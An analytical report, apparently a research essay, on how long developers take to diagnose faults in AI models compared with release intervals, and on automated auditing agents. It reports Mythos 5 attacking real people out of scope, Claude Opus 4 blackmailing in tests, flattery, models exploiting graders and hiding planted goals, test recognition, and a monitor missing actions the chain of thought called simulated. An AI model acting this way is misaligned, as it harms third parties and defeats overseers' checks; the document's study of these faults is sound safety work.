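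This weakens the case for diagnosis, but less than the headline figures suggest. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are both older than Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of runs, fewer than either of the newer models. The replication mainly shows that Mythos 5 was unusually bad. The older models also scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, so biased reasoning can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Without a diagnosis, developers can't say what the remaining 30% or so consists of. It may be partly an artefact, since the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

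Although the scores improved, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### A second investigation of the same model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

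AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, and both organisations published alignment analyses on 23 October, 87 days after the security team noticed the transfers. Some of that time may have been spent waiting. Anthropic said on 31 August that it was analysing both sets of incidents in depth, but on 9 September it described an assessment of the AISI transcripts as still planned.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's side of the work. The researchers took the summary that a model writes of its own progress when a transcript grows too long, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person it was about to target was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered after about four additions that an attack would harm a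 real person and was out of scope. When allowed to continue with all 16, it still attacked in every run. It attacked in 3 of 25 runs even when the summary included an explicit instruction not to.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a gap between statements and actions in six of the seven models they tested, including two from OpenAI. For some models, the gap was no longer clear when the question was only whether the person was real. The researchers suggest that the models' alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not pursue this further because they would have needed detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. After almost three months, the outside investigators had a good account of the behaviour and a hypothesis about the training.

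They also questioned the improvement in newer models. Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in this experiment, did not attack at all, but its reasoning more often mentioned that somebody might be testing its alignment, and models that mention this tend not to attack. Newer models may therefore behave better partly because they are better at recognising tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The best argument for continuing to look for a cause after the scores have improved is that a model that hides a fault during tests can get the same score as one that has lost it.

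### Other faults, from three days to a year

People have diagnosed faults much faster when somebody else planted them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the exercise that Amodei cited in his essay, a test of this kind called an auditing game. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from its graders, even by exploiting the graders' known biases, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using behavioural tests, sparse autoencoders and searches of the data. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

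Three days is probably close to a best case. The teams knew the model had a flaw, and the organisers had put the cause in the training data, where a search could find it. Nobody had to notify victims or retrain a large model to confirm the answer. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, which fits AISI's difficulty in tracing behaviour back to training. AI agents have since played the same game.

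OpenAI explained one real fault almost as quickly. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of the reward that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery.

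This investigation did not need interpretability because the fault had appeared between one version and the next, so OpenAI had a short list of changes to consider. By contrast, milder forms of Mythos 5's biased reasoning had appeared in models going back more than a year, and no single update stood out as the source.

Sparse autoencoders played a larger part in a third case. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it malicious on unrelated subjects. In June, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, compared a model's features before and after such training. A feature they called "toxic persona" became more active, and steering with it made the misbehaviour stronger or weaker. The researchers had chosen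 the bad examples themselves, so the four months between the two papers went into explaining how those examples affected behaviour on unrelated subjects. Finding unknown bad examples in a developer's training data is a different problem.

The blackmail case took longest to reach the public. Anthropic saw the behaviour in tests before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Models engaged in blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of test scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic published its explanation, *Teaching Claude Why*, in 2026. The fix included documents about the principles Claude should follow, stories in which AI systems behave well under pressure, and thousands of new scenarios with ethical choices. Explaining the principles and giving examples worked better than examples alone.

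But Haiku 4.5 had already scored zero on the blackmail test about five months after Opus 4's release. Either Anthropic understood enough of the cause to fix the behavior, or it fixed the behavior first and explained it later. Either way, the fix came sooner than the date of the explanation suggests.

| Case | Noticed | Explained | Main methods | Cause found? | Released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
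| Four Claude incidents | 24 July 2026 (first three) | 9 September 2026 | Transcripts, questions, activations, edited reruns, training data | No definitive root cause | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| AISI's incident | 28 July 2026 | 23 October 2026 | Edited reruns, questions, simulated scenarios | Training cause outside AISI's scope | At least Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Claude's blackmail | By May 2025 | 2026 | Comparing explanations and training methods | Largely | At least Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
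| GPT-4o's flattery | Late April 2025 | 2 May 2025 | Review of the update and its tests | Probably | None; OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Misalignment from narrow training | February 2025 | June 2025 | Sparse autoencoders, steering | Known from the start; mechanism found | GPT-4.1 and o3, not the models under study |
| Auditing game | Planted | Within 3 days | Tests, sparse autoencoders, training data | By three of four teams | Not applicable |
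| ChatGPT's goblins | After November 2025 | 2026, after GPT-5.4 | Outputs and training data | Yes | At least GPT-5.4 |

Dates of publication put only loose limits on the diagnosis time. Let *N* be the date when somebody noticed the fault and *P* the date when the developer published a cause. Investigators must have had the cause by *P*, so

*d* ≤ *P* − *N*

They may have had it weeks or months earlier. If *N* is also a publication date, as it is for misalignment from narrow training, even this limit fails, because someone may have noticed the fault well before reporting it.

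When an investigation ends without finding a cause, its length is a lower limit on the diagnosis time rather than an upper limit. Anthropic had still not found a definitive root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning after 47 days, so the diagnosis time for that fault is more than 47 days, by an unknown amount. If the missing alignment exercises count as a cause that developers could act on, 47 days becomes the upper limit instead. A developer that wants to appear to be keeping pace therefore has an incentive to count partial answers.

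### The slowest steps

In the Claude incidents, the slowest step with known dates was noticing the problem, which took months. The search itself found three incidents in about a day. Biased reasoning in a model's chain of thought can also make incidents harder to notice. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the chain of thought described the setting as simulated. With the chain of thought removed, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, so the delay in noticing may be the easiest to shorten.

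The work after the first disclosure took another 41 days. Anthropic dated the stages of the work but not the individual methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the activation readings took days or weeks, or how long the researchers waited for the extra training experiment. Interpretation was evidently difficult too, as the company reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning. Faster tools would not necessarily settle such disagreements.

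Tracing the behaviour back to training is still unfinished. For Mythos 5, the researchers had to search several generations of models, trained on different mixtures of tasks, for a fault that nobody had measured during training.

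## How quickly new models are developed

After 47 days of work, Anthropic still had not identified a definitive root cause of the biased reasoning behind its 2026 security incidents. Whether that is too slow depends on the training interval, the time from the start of one training run in which developers could use the answer to the start of the next. Developers announce their releases but seldom say when a run began, so outsiders have to estimate start dates from release dates.

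### Release dates since 2025

The table lists the main models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released between early 2025 and early December 2026. It leaves out smaller, cheaper and specialised versions, and Anthropic's Fable models, which come out alongside the Mythos models of the same number. "New" marks a model with new pretraining, and "reused" marks one that appears to build on an earlier pretrained network. For the others, it is unclear which applies.

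| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February) | GPT-4.5 (27 February, new) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) |
| April–June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (22 May) | o3 (16 April, reused) | |
| July–September 2025 | Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) | GPT-5 (7 August, reused) | |
| October–December 2025 | Opus 4.5 (24 November) | GPT-5.1 (12 November, reused), GPT-5.2 (11 December, reused) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November, new) |
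| January–March 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 February) | GPT-5.4 (5 March, reused) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February, reused) |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview (7 April), Opus 4.7 (16 April) | GPT-5.5 (23 April, new) | |
| May–early December 2026 | Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon (28 October), Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

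Across the three developers, the median was 75 days for intervals that ended in 2025 and 67 days for the six that ended between January and April 2026. With so few releases, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

The pace rose later in the year. A median requires every date, but an average requires only the first date, the last date and the number of releases:

average interval = (last date − first date) / (number of releases − 1)

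Anthropic released five of the listed models in the 273 days from 24 February to 24 November 2025, and eight in the 277 days from 5 February to 9 November 2026. The average time between its releases fell from 68 days to 40. OpenAI's average fell less, from 72 days in 2025 to at most 64 in 2026, because GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November.

Google DeepMind sped up the most. It released Gemini 3 Pro about eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro. Exactly a year after Gemini 3 Pro, it released Gemini 4 Neon, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted in November 2026 as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Gemini 4 Carbon had come out three weeks before Neon, at first only to selected users.

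Anthropic now develops the Opus and Mythos lines side by side and staggers their releases, so these averages understate the time between a model and its direct successor. Anthropic released four Mythos versions between 7 April and 9 November 2026, or one every 72 days on average. Investigators who find a fault in a Mythos model therefore have more time before its direct successor comes out than the 40-day average suggests. But if the fault comes from data that both lines share, the next Opus model may have it too.

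### New pretraining is much rarer

A company can release models much more often than it pretrains new base models. The Next Web reported that GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. If that is correct, OpenAI went almost 14 months between releases of fully retrained base models, and it released five other main models in that time.

Users can't easily tell which models share a pretrained network, because such models may behave very differently. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o, which later became too flattering, was also the base for o1, o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer. It also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-5.5 as the product of two years of research. Some of the decisions behind that model presumably date from 2024, so investigators who found the cause of a problem in early 2026 would have been too late to influence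 them.

The gap may have narrowed since then. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews with researchers for an OpenAI study. The researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI pretrained GPT-6.2 Astra from scratch, the gap between the releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra was less than seven months. However, the researchers' remark would fit equally well if OpenAI had continued pretraining an existing network on more text.

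There is even less evidence for the other two developers. Google DeepMind has only one model that is clearly new, Gemini 3 Pro, so there is no interval to measure. None of Anthropic's models in the table is clearly marked as new or not new.

### Testing before release

Developers who release models faster may also test them for less time, leaving them less chance to notice a fault before the next training run starts. Testing time at OpenAI seems to have shrunk between 2023 and 2025. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company's staff and outside testers had recently been given only days to evaluate some models, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4. OpenAI attributed the shorter times partly to automated tests. METR, which tested o3 before its release that month, also said it had little time.

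Outside testing before release has continued. METR (2025) evaluated the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before it came out in November 2025. But developers do not routinely publish how many days testers get, so there is not enough good data to show whether the time has shrunk further.

Anthropic asked its researchers in March 2026 how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, so they must have had the model at least a week before its release on 7 April. They may have had it for much longer.

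Developers also do more of their testing during training. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes new OpenAI rules that require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. On 7 August, while OpenAI was still running training experiments on Astra, it found preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted where researchers could run it. If developers test this way, the time between the end of training and release can shrink while the total amount of testing grows. Short gaps between releases also don't prove that each model is tested only briefly, because a company can test several models at once.

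### How much of the research AI does

AI could shorten all these intervals by taking over some of the work of building new models. The companies have started to publish measurements of this, and most show rapid growth.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures the quantity of code much more than its quality.

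Models can also work on longer tasks. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, then find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. By this measure, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic estimates that this length now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. The test tasks are all self-contained software problems, so the figures do not mean that Opus 4.6 could do half of everything an employee does in 12 hours.

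Another measure is the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this measure for public use. The Rundown AI puts the share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude supplies some of the ratings behind the figure, so the exact number may be unreliable.

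OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November 2026. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated that for delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share its agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers delegated different tasks in October than in March, so part of the improvement may come from their knowing better what to delegate.

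According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. That difference matters for training intervals because a project can only go as fast as its slowest essential part. According to OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

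Some of the most striking numbers measure only how much AI the companies use. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, or at least that nobody stops them from using this much, but a company's progress need not grow as fast as its use of agents.

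Anthropic measures ability more directly with a test it repeats for each release, in which the new model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so real training runs would not speed up by the same amount.

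That test fixed the goal in advance. Deciding what to try next is harder to automate. To test this, Anthropic asked Claude models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. A judging model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been good, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

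### From more code to faster research

Eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research, because researchers do other work too. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who notes that some colleagues disagree, estimated the effect with a standard economic model:

*U* = *M*^β

where *U* is the increase in what a researcher gets done, *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is about 2.8. The result barely changes if Kwa assumes that code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other, within reasonable limits.

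The result changes more if AI writes longer code for the same job. In an early METR trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4, which implies each researcher gets about twice as much done. Kwa's overall estimate is 2.5.

The company as a whole speeds up less, because research also needs compute. Kwa borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

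overall speed-up = *U*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *C* is the increase in compute. If compute stays the same, *C* is 1, and a *U* of 2.83 gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8. To double the overall pace without more compute, each researcher would have to get about 3.5 times as much done. The exponents are guesses, but the general point seems right. Anthropic has already met a bottleneck of this kind, as its people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

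Asking people how much faster they work is less reliable. In the March 2026 poll, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey in the report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because few people took part and such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

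In METR's trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a second experiment, which began that August, returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower (METR, 2026). The real gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. METR considers the result very weak evidence for the size of the change. We can infer little about the agents of late 2026 from the first trial, although it is often used to argue that AI does not speed up programming.

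### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best attempt to measure the total effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, compute and staffing. The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

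*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

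The 80% figure is the weakest part, because METR could not compare Anthropic with an identical company without AI. Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI introduced the first one in September 2024, well before agents did much research. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

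Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty about this, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Publicly stating that the factor was "about two" would have been more informative.

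### Choosing what to research

Benchmarks test models on already defined problems, so METR's figure may not apply to research with vaguer goals. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that came closer to such research. Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of the stronger model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of that gap in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

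At OpenAI, too, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. As of August, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote there. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for the November study criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop", though one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

Checking the agents' work also takes time. OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A developer that skips such checks in AI research risks building its next model on a mistake.

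The more often AI progress needs new ideas, the more models' weak research judgement limits the pace of development. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that big ideas come years apart. If so, models with poor research judgement could still shorten the time between one model and the next. The closely spaced releases of 2026 fit this view, although Anthropic sells such a model and so has a commercial interest in it.

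### Have training intervals shortened?

Faster research does not necessarily mean more frequent training runs. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A reader could take that to mean that the company trains twice as many models. But METR measured the rise in benchmark scores over time, which depends on two things:

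progress per year = gain per model / years between models

Suppose a developer used to release a new model every six months and gain 10 points each time, or 20 points a year. It could double that to 40 points a year by gaining 20 points every six months or 10 points every three months. Investigators would have twice as long to find a cause on the six-month schedule, but each new model would differ more from the one they had studied.

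AI agents can prepare a pretraining run sooner, but once it starts, its length depends mainly on how much compute it needs and how many chips are available. A company that prepares faster may use the time it saves to test more ideas before starting the run. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since the company's records began in January 2025, though the company also had more compute.

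The intervals between post-training runs have very probably shortened at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly every new version of a model needs some post-training, so more versions mean more runs. Public data don't show whether the intervals between pretraining runs have shortened. The only clear interval is OpenAI's 14 months, and a shorter one may have followed, depending on how OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra. Intervals can also lengthen, as when OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and Anthropic postponed a pretraining run.

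If each new version spends about as long in training and testing as the last, the time between releases roughly matches the time between the starts of post-training. Anthropic's 47-day investigation was longer than the average 40 days between its releases in 2026, but shorter than the 72 days between Mythos versions. Even if it had confirmed a cause, the investigation would probably have finished too late for another Anthropic model already in training, but perhaps in time for the next Mythos.

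Developers could replace this guesswork by publishing the month each training run started and which models share a pretrained network. Anthropic's proposed public measurements cover how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its compute, but not the dates of training runs.

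## Automated investigators and how well they work

Anthropic's 47-day investigation lasted longer than the average gap between its releases in 2026. Developers could shorten such investigations by handing part of the work to investigator agents, AI agents that examine another model with chat, data-search or interpretability tools. Anthropic introduced its first ones in July 2025 because auditing a model took a lot of researchers' time, and it saw a risk that people working unaided would fall behind as the number of models and the amount to check in each grew.

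Agents are also easier to test than people. Somebody who has played an auditing game knows the answer and can't play it again, but researchers can restart an agent as often as they like and measure how often it succeeds and which tools help it.

### How an agent investigates a model

An investigator agent is an ordinary language model run by a program. Researchers give it a list of tools and instructions to find out what is wrong with a target model. The agent requests an action, such as sending the target a message. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the agent's transcript and prompts the agent for the next step.

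The agent's basic tool is chat, which lets it write the target's system prompt, ask questions and hold long conversations. Sometimes the agent can write the opening words of the target's answer, so that the target continues from text it might not have produced itself. A data-search tool finds training documents by meaning as well as exact wording. Feature readouts list the sparse autoencoder features that were active while the target processed a text. The agent can also steer the target and compare its normal and steered answers to the same question.

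The agent then alternates between guessing and testing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop, in which an agent works out what individual components of small language models do, rather than looking for misbehaviour. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and chooses the next experiments. It stops when it is ready to state a final hypothesis, on average after 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component.

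Agents can lose track of a long investigation, so some keep notes. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps a research log and a separate list of suspected behaviours. At the end, it cuts the list to at most ten guesses, and another model checks whether any matches the behaviour the researchers planted.

In one investigation, the researchers had trained the target to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation, and not to admit this. An agent that could only chat with the target found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts, since it had little reason to ask about legislation.

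Another version of the agent also received a feature readout. To produce it, the researchers ran the target on 50 general prompts, recorded the most active features at each token, and discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme. Several of the remaining features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent guessed that the target had unusual views on AI policy and questioned it on the subject until it found that the target was biased against regulation of AI, but not against other regulation. With the readout, the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts.

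The readout was useful because it helped the agent decide what to ask about, and the agent then confirmed its guess through chat. Other tools did better in the same case. The agent succeeded 14 times out of 16 with activation oracles, which are models trained to give written answers to questions about activations. It succeeded 15 times with each of two tools that only prompt the target in unusual ways.

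Even the successful runs identified a behaviour without tracing it to its root cause, a set of invented documents that the researchers had used to train the target. The agent had no tool for searching those documents.

### Anthropic's first agents

Anthropic's July 2025 investigator, which could search training data, played the auditing game that three of four human teams had won. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was sticking to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

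Notes by Boyer (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, prepared for a reading group on the work, put the length of a run at three to eight hours and say that the combining agent started from ten reports. If those ten runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, then

chance that at least one run succeeds = 1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 75%

The combined success rate was much lower than that, so the combining agent probably often had the right answer among its reports but failed to pick it out. If so, running more copies would help less than expected, because somebody still has to recognise the correct report.

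Automated investigators are still impressively fast. Ten copies running in parallel take only as long as the slowest, so they could produce an answer within about a day, while the human teams had three days. But the human teams were more reliable, and a developer investigating a real fault has no known answer to check a quick result against.

Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to test it, which may have inflated the results despite some precautions. The agent needed either interpretability tools or data search to do well. According to Boyer, the agent's best success rate with any set of tools was 44%, but it did far worse when the interpretability tools had to cover the data from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. Developers investigating a real fault usually have to search all three, because they don't know which stage produced it.

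Anthropic built two other agents at the same time. One receives a description of a behaviour and writes a test that measures how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Developers need such a test to know whether a repair has worked. Boyer lists weaknesses including small samples and unrealistic prompts.

The other is a red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour that nobody has specified. It found 7 of the 10 behaviours that researchers had planted by writing them into the target model's instructions, which is simpler than training them in. The agent sometimes found a behaviour by using those instructions. It tried each of 255 starting ideas twice and kept the 60 most worrying conversations, which a person then had to review.

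Anthropic also used the agents on real models. The red-teaming agent found that Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into spiritual themes in long conversations, which Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The investigator found that real models would sometimes produce harmful content, but according to Boyer it missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail. Anthropic took longer to explain Claude's blackmail in public than any other case, so the company seems to have most needed help with a behaviour that the agent missed.

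### AuditBench

The July 2025 results came from one trained model and ten simple imitations. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released a much larger test, *AuditBench*, which consists of 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes its tests without solving the problem.

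Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 behaviours into the model in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having the behaviour. They then trained every model to stop confessing, again in two ways, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). Before this secrecy training, the models trained on documents revealed their behaviour in about 51% of answers to a set of test prompts. The more effective kind of secrecy training cut this to about 2%.

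The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before it had to submit its guesses. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools and ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set, for more than 11,000 investigations in all. Some overall results from the revised version of the paper follow.

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
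|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one of three unusual ways of prompting the target | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool has the target continue raw text without the usual chat formatting. Another has the target write the user's messages. The second tool helped the agent find a model that gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated staff of different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had trained the target.

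Tools that read or change the target's internals gave mixed results. On the easier models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker secrecy training, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%, but the best prompting tools did better. The internal tools made little difference on models trained on conversations. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with them than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit on any type of model, despite their success with AI regulation.

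Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of runs, agents given the raw-text tool never used it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those. In another case, the model being investigated cheated on coding tests. The feature readout pointed to competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

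A stronger agent would probably waste fewer clues. Haiku 4.5 was never one of the most capable models, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Their figures are therefore better evidence about which tools help a weak agent than about what the best agents of December 2026 can do.

Internal tools may also matter more for faults that chat can't reveal. Anthropic's researchers rebuilt the model from the original auditing game on Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly. They report that simple chat methods failed to uncover the model's hidden goal, but that a sparse autoencoder feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited its graders' biases. They did not test whether an investigator would have noticed or understood the feature.

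Developers need to know how often an auditing agent would flag a sound model, but *AuditBench* can't show this because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a smaller blind test. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of the others. Random guessing would have had a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. But the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, and a person shared the work, so the test doesn't show that agents can do this alone.

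### Agents that label a model's features

Features need labels before an agent can use a readout of them, and a large model has too many to label by hand. Developers already have language models write each label from a few texts that activate the feature, but these labels are often wrong or too vague.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) divides the work between two agents. One looks for features related to a topic the user names, such as Spanish or explosives. It runs prompts on that topic and on others through the model and keeps the features that are clearly more active on the chosen topic. Another model screens the candidates and discards at least 96% of them.

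The second agent explains the features that remain. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then checks which ones do. It scores the hypothesis on seven measures, looks at where it scored worst, and revises it. One feature had been automatically labelled as expressions of knowledge about technology. It actually responded to informal French, which the agent recognised in all four of its revisions. For another feature, quite different explanations fitted about equally well, and the agent reported that the feature had no single meaning.

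The main result is less convincing than these examples. Across features in small open models, at least one of the agent's revisions scored better than the original label 64% to 83% of the time, depending on which model ran the agent. But the agent could make up to four revisions for each original. If all five descriptions were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would still come first 80% of the time. The agent also wrote its revisions to improve the same measures used to rank them. The examples suggest that testing improves some labels, but these percentages don't show how many.

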